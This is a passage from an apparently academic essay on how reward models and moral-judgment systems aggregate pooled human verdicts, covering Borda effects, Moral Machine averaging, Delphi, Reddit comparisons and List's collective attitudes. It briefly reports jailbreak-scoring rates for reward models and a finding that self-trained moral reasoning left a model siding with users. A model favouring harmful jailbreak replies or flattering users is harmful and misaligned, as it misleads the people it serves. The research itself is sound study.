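A general rule explains the tie between A, B and C. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell study *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input. The rater's identity is an example, because developers usually pool comparisons anonymously. They prove that a model trained on pooled comparisons implicitly ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average share of votes that an option wins against the others. Apart from scale, this is the same as adding up ranks, the rule that would have given Agnes the job in Pettigrew's hiring committee.

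The proof uses the same slope as the calculation above. At the minimum, each option's predicted vote shares have the same average as its actual vote shares. An option with a higher score has a higher predicted share against any opponent, so the scores rank the options in the same order as their actual averages. In the affair example, each reply wins 2/3 of the votes against one rival and 1/3 against the other, so all three averages are 1/2.

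A Borda winner may be nobody's first choice. Suppose three raters rank four replies from best to worst, the first as A, M, B, C, the second as B, M, C, A, and the third as C, M, A, B. M wins six votes across its comparisons with the other three replies, and each of the others wins four. The reward model then gives its top score to M, which every rater put second. Halpern and Micha describe this as favouring broadly acceptable replies over deeply supported ones, and report the classic complaint that it favours bland answers.

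The rule can also rank another option above a majority's first choice. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. If each person compares every pair of colours, red wins seven comparisons, blue six and green two, so the reward model scores red highest even though most of the group prefers blue.

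The result changes if the developer replaces the votes on each pair with a majority label before training. According to Halpern and Micha, many prominent developers do this, and the model then follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, so this data-cleaning step puts blue first. The Borda result also assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs and a separate score for every option. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that reward training matches the majority preference on each pair if a single evaluator labels each comparison. The voting rule a model follows therefore depends partly on how the developer happened to collect the data.

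Comparisons also don't record how much an outcome matters to each rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The information is a minor nuisance to the majority, but some of the others may need it to afford college. If each user's gain or loss were averaged instead, the result could favour mentioning the grant more.

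Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on reward models built from real language models. They used an Anthropic dataset in which raters chose the more helpful reply in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. They checked how the models scored replies to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 52% of these prompts, and a model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did so for 4%. The model trained on the pooled comparisons did so for 25%, a standard that raters had not been told to apply in either half of the dataset.

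### Cases that no rater saw

Under Borda's rule, if every rater prefers *a* to *b*, then *a* gets the higher score. A reward model trained this way could therefore never rank two options against every rater's preference, as long as it could score each option separately. But real reward models have to score text that no rater has seen, so they compute scores from features that many texts share, and the guarantee no longer holds.

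Suppose a reward model detects only how honest and how kind a reply is, and adds the two together with a fixed weight on each. Every rater values both qualities. Six in ten count kindness double, and four in ten count honesty double. The developer shows them two pairs of replies and asks whether they prefer the second reply in each pair to the first:

| How the second reply differs | Raters who count kindness double (60%) | Raters who count honesty double (40%) | Share who prefer it |
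|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points more honest, 2 points less kind | no (3 − 4 = −1) | yes (6 − 2 = 4) | 40% |
| 2 points less honest, 3 points kinder | yes (−2 + 6 = 4) | no (−4 + 3 = −1) | 60% |

Only one pair of weights, about −0.08 for honesty and +0.08 for kindness, reproduces both vote shares. With these weights, the model fits its training data perfectly. But if two new replies are equally kind, it scores the less honest one higher, while every rater would choose the more honest one. This unheld verdict arises without any vote on premises or any contradiction between majorities. In both comparisons, the majority chose the kinder and less honest reply, and the votes don't show that they gave up honesty reluctantly.

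More data would often fix this. A few comparisons between equally kind replies would show that everyone values honesty. But *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that more data can't always help. The proof covers reward models that add up weighted features and are trained with any of a broad family of formulas, including Bradley–Terry. For some combinations of raters and replies, the trained model prefers one reply to another when every rater prefers the reverse, even though the training data contain every rater's complete ranking. All the comparisons share the same few weights, so the model may fit the others better by getting the unanimous one wrong. Training on majority labels doesn't solve the problem, because any way of setting the weights from majority preferences alone also fails in some cases.

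Halpern and Micha report that later work extends the result to more flexible models. These theorems show that such failures exist, but not how common they are in the large neural networks that developers use. Milder divergences, such as Ben's disagreement with the model about the cash machine, are probably very common.

### From popular premises to an unpopular conclusion

A model can also reach a verdict by reasoning, and many current language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In the version of the epilepsy case with three conditions for blame, two in three raters accepted each condition, but none blamed the employee. A model trained on all their votes would learn a probability of 2/3 for each condition and close to zero for blame. If a user asks directly whether she is blameworthy, the model answers no, as every rater did.

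Suppose the user instead asks the model to think through the case step by step. The model outputs the more probable answer on harm, then on justification, then on foreseeable risk, and each answer is yes. It then applies the raters' shared principle and concludes that she is blameworthy. It has followed a premise-driven procedure that no developer chose. Even a model that treated the three shares as independent probabilities and multiplied them would give blame a probability of 8/27, or about 30%, although no rater blamed her.

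The same model can give either answer, because the wording of the question determines how it reaches one. If developers then train the model on its own reasoning, the second answer may replace the first.

### A test with simulated societies

Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, directly tested whether a language model picks up contradictions from the combined views of individually consistent authors. The study used small models and appeared shortly before ChatGPT, so it is dated. Its advantage is that the researchers had created the authors and so knew exactly what each one believed.

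The researchers simulated societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author had a fixed order for some of 200 items, which can be pictured as tennis players ranked by height. Authors wrote in an artificial language that could only say that one player is taller or shorter than another. They wrote only what they believed, and their texts contained simple arguments, such as "2 is taller than 9, 9 is taller than 1, 2 is taller than 1". The share of the order that all authors agreed on was set at one of four levels, from none to three quarters. In half of the societies, authors could write about any pair they had a view on, and in the other half only about players close together in their order. This gave 24 types of society. The researchers created five of each, 120 in all, and each society produced 101,000 texts.

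They trained a separate T5 model, a language model from Google, for each society, starting from random weights so it learned only from that society's texts. To measure a model's belief about two players, they hid the word for "taller" or "shorter" and recorded the probability the model gave each. They compared this with the *vote ratio*, the share of authors who held the belief. An author who had no view on the pair, or couldn't express it, counted as half a vote.

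The models' probabilities were close to the vote ratios when most authors had a view they could express, and further from them when many did not. The cross-entropy calculation predicts this, although here the votes came from ordinary, unlabeled text.

Betz and Richardson then looked for contradictions. Three statements such as "*a* is taller than *b*", "*b* is taller than *c*" and "*c* is taller than *a*" can't all be true. They counted a violation whenever the two lowest of the three probabilities added up to more than 1. If all three are 2/3, like the shares in the affair example, the two lowest add up to 4/3. Some models had violations in as many as one in five sets of statements. Models tended to have more violations when their society's vote ratios had more, with a correlation of 0.54.

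Betz and Richardson conclude, for lack of another explanation, that the contradictions come from how the models aggregate judgments. The correlation supports this conclusion, but it corresponds to only about 29% of the variation between models, so other causes probably contributed. Most of the models were more confident than the vote ratios warranted, and they tracked the votes poorly on pairs that few authors had written about.

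The count of violations also depends on what a probability of 2/3 means. Betz and Richardson took their limit from fuzzy logic, which treats truth as a matter of degree. Under ordinary probability theory, three statements that can't all be true may have probabilities that add up to 2, so three values of 2/3 are acceptable. The vote shares of consistent authors always pass this weaker test if every author expresses a view on all three statements. The model's output contains no mistake if it is read as an estimate of how many authors would agree. *Are language models rational?* (2024) similarly argues that coherence norms generally don't apply to a model trained only to predict text, because the only standard for its internal states is how well it learns the data. This defence is much weaker when a system has to round each probability to a single answer.

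### Why repairing the contradictions leads away from the votes

The second half of the experiment tried to remove the contradictions. Betz and Richardson took their inspiration from *reflective equilibrium*, a method associated with the philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls, in which a person goes back and forth between general principles and particular judgments, revising either until they fit together. The model's version worked as follows:

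1. The researchers prompted the model with statements to which it gave a high probability, and it continued them as texts.
2. They kept the well-formed texts that the model rated as most likely.
3. They hid the words for "taller" and "shorter" in those texts and trained the model to fill them in.
4. They repeated this 600 times, with four separate runs for each of the 120 models.

Contradictions fell sharply. Among models trained on societies of 15 strongly disagreeing authors who could write only about nearby pairs, the share of violated constraints fell from roughly 15% to under 4%. Further training on the original authors' texts brought no comparable improvement, as one would expect if the contradictions lay in the votes themselves.

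The difference came from the texts the models wrote themselves. The models had learned from the authors how to draw conclusions as well as what to believe. A model would start from statements it rated as probable, follow the pattern of an argument, and reach a conclusion it had rated as improbable when asked directly. As in the epilepsy case, popular premises led to an unpopular conclusion. Here, training on the text then raised the probability the model gave to that conclusion.

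When the majority views form a cycle, the model can only become consistent by abandoning a statement that most of the authors believe. Self-training never returns to the authors' texts, so nothing brings the model back towards them. Betz and Richardson measured how far each model drifted from its own starting beliefs. The drift rose quickly and then levelled off, and it was greatest in the models that began with the most contradictions. Some of the early drift may have brought models closer to the votes, since the first steps reduced their excess confidence. But in some runs confidence later rose above the level of the votes again.

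One person could hold the repaired model's outlook. But nothing in the procedure steers the model towards any actual author's order, and there are too many ways to order 200 players for it to match one by chance. A developer who wants a model to be both faithful to its raters and free of contradictions may have to give up some of one to get the other.

It is uncertain how far these findings carry over to moral verdicts. The artificial language had no way to express "because", "unless" or "ought". Disagreements about height also have a correct answer in principle, although the simulation didn't include one. Betz and Richardson left open whether the contradictions in larger models such as GPT-3 come from aggregation, and whether self-training would remove them.

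Later work on larger models has focused more on fixing contradictions than on explaining them. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a general theory of how language models can improve by making their outputs fit together. It connects this to reflective equilibrium and reports experiments in which greater coherence came with greater accuracy and truthfulness. It does not trace a model's contradictions to disagreements among the people who wrote its training text, so for large models that part of the explanation is still a hypothesis.

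The evidence is less encouraging on moral questions. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers trained Gemma-4 4B, a small open model from Google, on dilemmas from classical literature, with rewards from a tournament in which the model judged the quality of its own arguments. Training made its verdicts less sensitive to the order in which material was presented, but did not improve its moral judgment. On a test built from online posts about personal conflicts, it was as likely as before to side with the user and more likely to accept the user's framing of the situation. It also became worse at matching fables to their meaning.

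## What have models built from pooled moral verdicts turned out to say?

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors choose which of two groups a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18,254,285 of these choices, from 1,303,778 people, to build a system that makes such choices automatically. The system fits a separate model to each voter before pooling, whereas a reward model learns from comparisons that are already pooled.

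### One summary voter for 1.3 million people

The researchers described each outcome with 23 numbers, such as whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and how many pregnant women, female doctors or dogs were among them. Each voter's model is a list of 23 weights, β. It gives an outcome *x* the score β·*x*, which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The voter prefers *x* to *z* with probability Φ(β·(*x* − *z*)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 much as σ does in the Bradley–Terry model. The summary voter has the average weights of all *N* voters:

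β̂ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_*N*)/*N*.

In a dilemma, the system selects the outcome with the highest value of β̂·*x*. The researchers wanted a single list of weights because a car could not run 1.3 million models in time during an emergency.

Suppose outcomes have only two features, the number of passengers saved and the number of pedestrians saved. Voter 1 cares only about passengers and has the weights (1, 0). Voter 2 cares only about pedestrians and has the weights (0, 1). The summary voter's weights are (0.5, 0.5).

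| Outcome | Voter 1's score | Voter 2's score | Summary voter's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save three passengers (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Save three pedestrians (0, 3) | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Save two of each (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The system saves two of each, which neither voter ranks first. "Saving two of each is best" is therefore an unheld verdict, like the hiring committee's verdict that Caleb was the best candidate. Many people outside the example would probably prefer this option, because it saves four people instead of three.

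If we compare the outcomes in pairs, though, at least one voter agrees with each of the summary voter's verdicts. Voter 2 would rather save two of each than three passengers, and voter 1 would rather save two of each than three pedestrians. In general, the summary voter's score gap between two outcomes, β̂·(*x* − *y*), is the average of the voters' own gaps, so if every voter scores *x* above *y*, the summary voter does too. Moral Machine dilemmas have only two outcomes, so whichever one the system selects, at least one voter's model also scores it higher.

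A reward model comes with no such guarantee. In the earlier example of the honest and kind replies, the model learned to penalise honesty, although every rater valued it. If the developer had fitted a separate model to each rater's verdicts and averaged the weights, honesty would have had a weight of 1.4 and kindness 1.6.

The guarantee covers the fitted weights, which may not match what the voters think. The average voter made about 14 comparisons, too few to estimate 23 weights precisely, and the researchers acknowledge that this may not be enough for accurate models of individual voters. In their simulation with 10 features, weights fitted to 30 comparisons per voter produced the same winner as the true weights 84.3% of the time, and 100 comparisons raised this to 92.4%.

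The researchers also checked how much the averaging step changes the result. On 3,000 test cases, they compared the summary voter's choice with the Borda winner among the fitted voters, which they estimated by sampling. The two matched 98.2% of the time when there were two outcomes and 95.1% when there were ten. With two outcomes, the Borda winner is the majority's choice, so the summary voter almost always sides with the majority of the fitted voters. The researchers could not compare it with a vote of the real 1.3 million people, who never voted on the same set of cases.

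Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that plurality voting, the Borda count, the Copeland rule and many other voting rules would all accept the outcome that the summary voter scores highest. But the theorem treats the electorate as noisy copies of the summary voter. In the table above, a plurality vote between the two actual voters would give one vote each to saving three passengers and saving three pedestrians, and none to saving two of each. The averaging that produces the summary voter settles how to trade one voter's wishes against the other's before the theorem applies.

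Almost certainly no voter shares the summary voter's full ranking of outcomes, because that would require having all 23 weights in the same proportions. Matching its answers on the recorded dilemmas is much easier. Suppose that each visitor had a 75% chance of agreeing with the summary voter on each dilemma, independently of the others. About 2.4% of visitors, or roughly 31,000 people, would then agree on all 13 dilemmas in a session. Thousands of people may therefore have agreed with the summary voter on every dilemma they answered without sharing its full ranking.

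### How much a minority counts

Averaging can also favour the larger group by more than its size would justify. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, imagine a population made up of a majority and a minority, where everyone within a group has the same weights. They scale each group's weights to the same length, so that only the direction matters, and measure disagreement by the angle θ between the two directions. If the minority makes up a share α of the population and everyone answers honestly, the average lies at an angle φ from the majority's direction, where

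tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ).

The minority gets its way in a share φ/θ of the disputed cases. For a minority of 30%, the formula gives these results:

| Angle between the groups | Share of all cases they dispute | Share of disputed cases the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |
| 170° | 94% | 4.3% |

The more the groups disagree, the further the minority falls below a proportional share.

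The minority does even worse if people exaggerate their views to pull the average their way. Feffer and colleagues prove that, whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average equal its own true weights. An outcome is stable if neither group could do better by changing only its own report. With a 30% minority, stable outcomes exist as long as the angle between the groups is less than about 155°, and in all of them the majority wins every disputed case. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to exaggerate, since their answers controlled no cars, but voters on a system with real consequences might.

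This objection differs from the objection that the summary voter's view is nobody's, and one can apply where the other does not. If both groups are honest, the average matches neither group's view, and the minority wins some of the disputes. If both exaggerate and reach a stable outcome, the average is exactly what every member of the majority believes, and the minority has no influence on the system's decisions.

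### What Delphi learned from

Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a dataset that Jiang, Hwang and colleagues called a "moral textbook customized for machines" in *Delphi* (2021). They compiled it from existing datasets and used templates to turn the entries into questions and answers. In the version Jiang and colleagues describe in 2025, about 1.5 million of the 1.7 million judgments come from Social Chemistry, a collection of crowdworkers' rules of thumb about everyday situations. Another 144,000 come from Moral Stories (short stories about moral and immoral actions), 28,000 from Social Bias Frames (which concerns offensive social media posts), and 21,000 from ETHICS.

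A typical entry in Delphi's training data pairs a situation with one annotator's written response. Much of the pooling therefore happens during training, when the model fits different people's responses to similar situations. Delphi is a poor test of the discursive dilemma because its raters mostly didn't vote on a common list of premises and conclusions.

The researchers' claims about Delphi became more modest over time. In the 2021 paper, they credited it with "strong moral reasoning capabilities" and reported that human judges accepted up to 92.1% of its answers, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that was given no examples. In the 2025 version, they presented Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgments of US participants. They compared the project to the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgments about particular cases and look for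 the principles behind them. Rawls later developed this proposal into reflective equilibrium, and the researchers said that Delphi covers only the half that starts from particular judgments.

They also argue that learning from many people's judgments limits the influence of the researchers' own values, since nobody has to choose a moral theory for the machine. The researchers still had to choose the datasets and templates, and they acknowledge that some value-laden choices were unavoidable.

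### Does averaging make Delphi's ethics inconsistent?

In the best-known academic criticism of Delphi, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) come close to saying that nobody holds its views. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, which develops *A Word on Machine Ethics*, argues that Delphi bases its judgments on an alleged moral common sense "which no one individual holds or is accountable for".

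They distinguish describing moral views from endorsing them. A survey can report conflicting views because people do disagree. But a system that answers "it's wrong" is telling the user what not to do, whatever its builders intended. The diversity that makes the Norm Bank a good survey is a defect in such a system, because a moral outlook can't include both sides of every disagreement. They argue that praising this diversity amounts to saying that an ideal ethical model should contradict itself.

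They also reject the analogy with the wisdom of crowds. In a famous contest, the average of many guesses at an ox's weight came very close to the true figure. That worked because the ox had a weight that anyone could check. An average of moral judgments often reflects the status quo. People change their moral views partly by arguing with the majority, and dissenters have nobody to argue with when the verdicts come from a trained model.

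Conflicting judgments in the training data don't lead to inconsistency as directly as Talat and colleagues suggest, because a model can still give one answer to each question. As the tables of majority votes showed, those answers can contradict each other only if the questions are logically connected. Talat and colleagues give no example of two Delphi answers that contradict each other in this way.

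Its examples are better evidence that Delphi's answers lack coherence, which for Kornhauser and Sager means following from a few principles that fit together. Delphi says "it's bad" to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, and "you shouldn't" drink coffee if you are Mormon or if you are pregnant. The answer about Mormons presumably reflects a religious rule and the others are about health, but all three are worded as moral judgments. An annotator who wrote one of them may not have regarded it as a moral verdict.

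Delphi's outputs sometimes contradict each other, for reasons that seem to have little to do with averaging. The model gives both a short answer and a class, which can be "good", "discretionary" or "bad". In one of the 2021 examples, the short answer on wearing pyjamas to a pyjama party is "it's expected", but the class is "bad".

### Whose judgments Delphi resembles

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkir (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave Delphi standard questionnaires about morality. Despite some inconsistencies, its answers tended to mirror the moral principles associated with the demographic groups that had annotated its data. This is evidence against the claim that nobody holds Delphi's outlook. If its answers had come from an arbitrary mixture of views, we would have no particular reason to expect them to resemble those of a recognisable group.

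Jiang and colleagues write in their 2025 paper that Delphi mainly captures the moral expectations of part of the US population in the twenty-first century. Some of its answers vary by country. It labels greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it also labels eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people consider it unclean. An American default would explain that answer better than a blend of the world's moral views would.

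A model can resemble a group without sharing the view of any person in it, because a group's typical answers to a questionnaire are a summary and may not all be held by any one member. Delphi's full set of judgments may well match no annotator's, but its answers would probably surprise its annotators less than they would surprise people elsewhere.

Some of Delphi's answers would surprise almost anyone. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes makes mistakes that people rarely make, and give the query "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors to Delphi's website found it relatively easy to get racist, sexist or pro-genocidal answers. They also got answers that spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children was okay but spending $15 billion was wasteful.

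These answers are the best candidates in Delphi for verdicts that no annotator held. It is hard to believe that any annotator approved of genocide as a way to create jobs, but nobody asked the annotators these questions, so we can't be sure they would all have rejected the answers. The model probably gave these answers because it was extending judgments about ordinary situations to text unlike anything in its training data. This differs from the case of the employee who revealed a colleague's epilepsy, where each condition for blame had majority support.

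A test on human rights shows how hard it can be to tell a rater's view from a model's mistake. The researchers gave Delphi about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", that combined 38 rights with 213 social groups. Delphi failed to affirm 1.3% of them. The failure rate was highest, at about 6%, for groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers changed the wording to say that people *should* have each right, the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Delphi may therefore have treated many of the original statements as claims about how the world treats poor people. If so, its answers would be weak evidence of what the annotators thought poor people deserved.

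### Chatbots and the crowd on Reddit

The next two studies compare chatbots with Reddit users, whom the researchers did not select to rate the chatbots' outputs. Chatbots also learn from much more than pooled moral verdicts, including vast amounts of ordinary text and their developers' instructions. The studies can therefore show that a chatbot's moral answers differ from a crowd's, but not that aggregation caused the difference.

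Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave seven models 10,826 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models could blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. The researchers compared their verdicts with each post's highest-scoring comment, which the forum treats as its official verdict. All seven models are now well out of date. These are the results for four of them:

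| | Blames only the other party | Blames only the poster |
|---|---|---|
| Top Reddit comment | 76.4% | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 12.7% |
| Claude Haiku | 86.9% | 8.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 79.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% |

GPT-4's verdict totals are close to Reddit's, but it often gave different verdicts on individual posts. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.34 against the top comments, the best result of any model. Its verdicts were fairly stable. When the researchers asked it again, its answers scored 0.85 against its earlier ones.

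In one post, a woman said she had refused to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for her 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety. The top commenter blamed the poster. Two models gave the same verdict, two put the sister at fault, two put neither at fault and one put both at fault.

This study shows that models diverge from the official verdict, but not that they diverge from everyone who commented. The researchers collected 476,183 comments with verdicts, about 44 per post, so their data could be used to count how often a model gave a verdict that no commenter gave. They instead report that, for the two main verdicts, the more of the seven models chose a verdict, the larger the share of commenters who had chosen it too. Llama 2 blamed the poster so often that it probably gave some verdicts no commenter shared. But its repeated answers agreed with one another at only 0.37, which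 suggests an unreliable model more than an unusual moral outlook.

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with the whole spread of human opinion. They took 1,618 dilemmas from the same forum, with 51,776 judgments from commenters. They had a language model rewrite the dilemmas so that the tested models would be less likely to recognise them, then asked ten models about each dilemma as many times as there were human judgments. The gap is the difference between the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable and the share of the model's answers that called it acceptable. The best single models, from OpenAI, had an average gap of 0.25, followed by Claude models at 0.28. Drawing answers from several models reduced the gap to 0.22.

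The models came close to the human split when people largely agreed. When people were almost evenly divided, the gap rose to about 0.30 for the mixed group of models and 0.34 for the OpenAI models. A model that always sided with the majority would produce the same pattern, because its gap would equal the minority's share, which is 0.1 when 90% of people agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. On an evenly divided question, about half the people accept whichever verdict the model gives. The study therefore shows that models fail to reproduce the spread of human opinion, but it does not show that they reach verdicts everyone rejects.

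The same caution applies to the models' reasons. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models mentioned into 60 categories. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of the people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the people's. The models therefore relied on a narrower range of values than the commenters did as a group. But the human figures pool thousands of commenters, and any one of them might rely on a few favourite values as heavily as a model does, so a model could still be just like some individual commenter.

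The models can also produce a wider range of verdicts than they do by default. The researchers added sets of values to the prompt, sampling them in proportion to how often people had mentioned them on similar topics. This reduced the average gap from 0.22 to 0.08, and from 0.24 to 0.11 on 300 new dilemmas.

### A model compared with its own raters

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026), a study of hate speech, comes closer to the question because it compares models with the people who labelled the data. It uses HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. These labels depend on where a person draws the line between offence and hatred, though they aren't quite moral verdicts. A post's three labellers disagreed in 48.7% of the training posts.

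Carelessness doesn't seem to explain most of this disagreement. The crowdworkers also marked the words that justified their labels. When one chose "hate speech" and another chose "offensive", they often marked many of the same words, and sometimes exactly the same words.

The researchers trained one version of BERT, a small language model from 2018, on majority labels and another on vote shares. A third version learned to predict 106 individual annotators separately and then averaged the predictions. The researchers scored all three against the majority label on posts held back from training:

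| | Trained on majority labels | Trained on vote shares | Trained on individual annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Matches a dissenting annotator on disputed posts | 29.1% | 30.8% | 30.7% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that majority voting silences minority values and that none of the three training methods fixes this. The clearest evidence comes from posts where annotators were split between the labels "hate speech" and "offensive". The majority-label model's wrong answers on these posts had an average confidence of 71%, compared with about 50% for the model of individual annotators. A user who saw the more confident output would have little idea that the annotators had disagreed.

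The accuracy figures support the conclusion less well. A prediction that agrees with the dissenter is counted as wrong, so low accuracy on disputed posts doesn't by itself mean minority verdicts had no influence on the model. A model that copied one of the three annotators at random on each disputed post would agree with the dissenter a third of the time, and the trained models agreed with the dissenter almost as often.

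The unanimous posts are more revealing, because a wrong prediction on one of them is a label that none of the post's own three annotators chose. The majority-label model was about 80% accurate on these posts, so it made such a prediction on about one in five.

On some disputed posts, the model may also have chosen a label that no rater chose. A two-to-one vote leaves one label without votes. If the model matched the majority on 57.9% of these posts and the dissenter on 29.1%, it chose that label on the remaining 13%. The 13% is uncertain because the paper also reports that about 70% of predictions on disputed posts matched the majority, which doesn't fit its own accuracy figure.

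The errors on unanimous posts are the clearest measured cases of a model trained on pooled verdicts giving a different verdict from everyone who judged the same item. The three annotators agreed on these posts, so conflict among them can't explain the errors. The model failed to predict their verdict, and a better model trained on the same majority labels might make far fewer of these errors.

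## What kind of collective attitude, if any, does the model express?

Suppose a model labels a post "hate speech" when all three of the post's annotators chose "offensive". The label doesn't match any annotator's opinion, but it could still be their opinion as a group, since people often say that a group thinks something without meaning that each member does. In his paper on collective attitudes, List distinguishes three things they may mean, and a trained model's verdict does not easily qualify as any of them.

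### Three ways for a group to think something

An *aggregate attitude* summarizes the members' attitudes using some aggregation rule. List's examples, from 2014, include the claims that climate scientists believe in human-induced climate change and that the current generation of teenagers likes Facebook. The summary need not affect the group. The teenagers may never hear of it, and may have nothing in common except when they were born. It is mostly useful to whoever compiled it, such as a pollster.

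An observer can also infer an aggregate attitude from what people do. In the Iowa Presidential Election Market, people trade bets that pay one dollar if a particular party's candidate wins. Someone who gives the candidate a 60% chance should be willing to pay up to 60 cents, so the market price reflects the traders' combined estimate.

A *common attitude* is one that every member of a group holds and believes the others hold. Every member also believes that the others believe this, and so on. For example, a currency keeps its value only while people hold a common belief that it has value.

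A *corporate attitude* is one that a group holds and acts on as an agent in its own right. List thinks that the US Supreme Court, commercial companies and states can have corporate attitudes, but that the people who happen to be in Times Square can't, because nothing organises them. The members don't have to share a corporate attitude or even know about it. For example, a state may act on its intelligence services' beliefs about matters that most citizens have never considered.

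These attitudes depend on individuals in different ways. One thing *supervenes* on another if the first can't differ unless the second does. According to List, an aggregate attitude has *propositionwise supervenience*, meaning the collective verdict on a question depends only on the members' verdicts (or bets) on that same question. Under majority rule, for example, a group's verdict on blame can't change unless some member's verdict on blame changes. A common attitude also depends on what members believe about one another's views on the question. A corporate attitude can depend on members' views about many connected questions, and on other things they contribute to the group.

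List and Pettit (2006), in *Group agency and supervenience*, argue that a rational group's verdict on a proposition has to depend on the members' whole judgment sets, a relation they call *setwise* supervenience. The verdict can't in general be a function of the members' verdicts on that proposition alone, because a group that decides each question separately may contradict itself.

Amira, Ben and Chloe each reject a different one of the three conditions for blaming the employee who revealed her colleague's epilepsy. Each therefore rejects blame, but a premise-driven procedure returns "blameworthy". Suppose Ben now decides that the harm wasn't serious after all. Serious harm then has one supporter instead of two, so the procedure returns "not blameworthy", although nobody has changed their own verdict on blame.

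### Is the model's verdict a summary of the raters' verdicts?

A trained model can break propositionwise supervenience even if nobody votes on premises. In the earlier example, raters compared two pairs of replies, and in each pair they had to trade honesty against kindness. Six in ten raters counted kindness double and four in ten counted honesty double. Suppose a third of the raters who favoured kindness start to weigh the two equally. They now also accept the trade in the first pair, which gains three points of honesty for two of kindness. Their answer on the second pair stays the same.

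| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who accept less kindness for more honesty (first pair) | 40% | 60% |
| Raters who accept less honesty for more kindness (second pair) | 60% | 60% |
| Model's weight on honesty | −0.08 | 0.41 |
| Model's weight on kindness | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Raters who prefer the more honest of two equally kind replies | 100% | 100% |
| Which of those two replies the model scores higher | the less honest | the more honest |

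The raters were unanimous throughout about the two equally kind replies, but votes on a different question reversed the model's verdict on them. So its verdict isn't an aggregate attitude in List's strict sense.

A model could pass List's test if it stored a separate answer to every question, as a spreadsheet of votes does. Ordinary models come close to this on questions that many raters answered, because training on vote shares moves their probabilities towards those shares. But a model that could not apply what it learned from one question to another would be useless on new cases. Amira, Ben and Chloe never voted on the cash machine, so there were no votes on that question to summarise.

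The model seems to estimate an aggregate attitude rather than express one, though a defender of the model could argue otherwise from List's definition. That definition is looser than his test, since it lets a summary come from any "aggregation rule or statistical criterion", and the defender could say that training is such a criterion. But the model is more like a pollster who predicts how one town will vote from polls in neighbouring towns. The town's opinion depends only on its own residents, while the forecast depends on everyone polled and can be wrong about the town. The model's first verdict on honesty was wrong about its raters in the same way.

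The model's verdicts also depend on more than the raters' judgments. In the example of the friend whose husband is having an affair, the developer changed the ranking of the three replies just by asking raters to compare one pair more often. Every rater's judgment set stayed the same, so the ranking didn't supervene setwise on those sets either. We can restore supervenience by counting the whole training process as part of the aggregation rule, since List says supervenience holds only relative to a rule. For a chatbot, though, that "rule" would include everything the model had already learned from other people's writing.

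### An attitude that everyone attributes to everyone else

The verdict that the employee is blameworthy can't be a common attitude, because none of the raters holds it. Even a verdict that all of them hold may not be common, because if they worked separately and never saw one another's answers, they may not know that they agree.

A model could, however, create the appearance of a common attitude. List describes cases in which everyone believes the others hold a view, although nobody does. A milder version occurs on university campuses, where students think others are more comfortable with heavy drinking than they are themselves, which may help keep the drinking going. If a developer advertises a model's verdicts as what people think, Amira, Ben and Chloe may each conclude that the other two blame the employee, and keep quiet about their own doubts. List expects such false impressions to be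 fragile, because a few people saying publicly what they think may be enough to end them.

### Potential corporate attitudes

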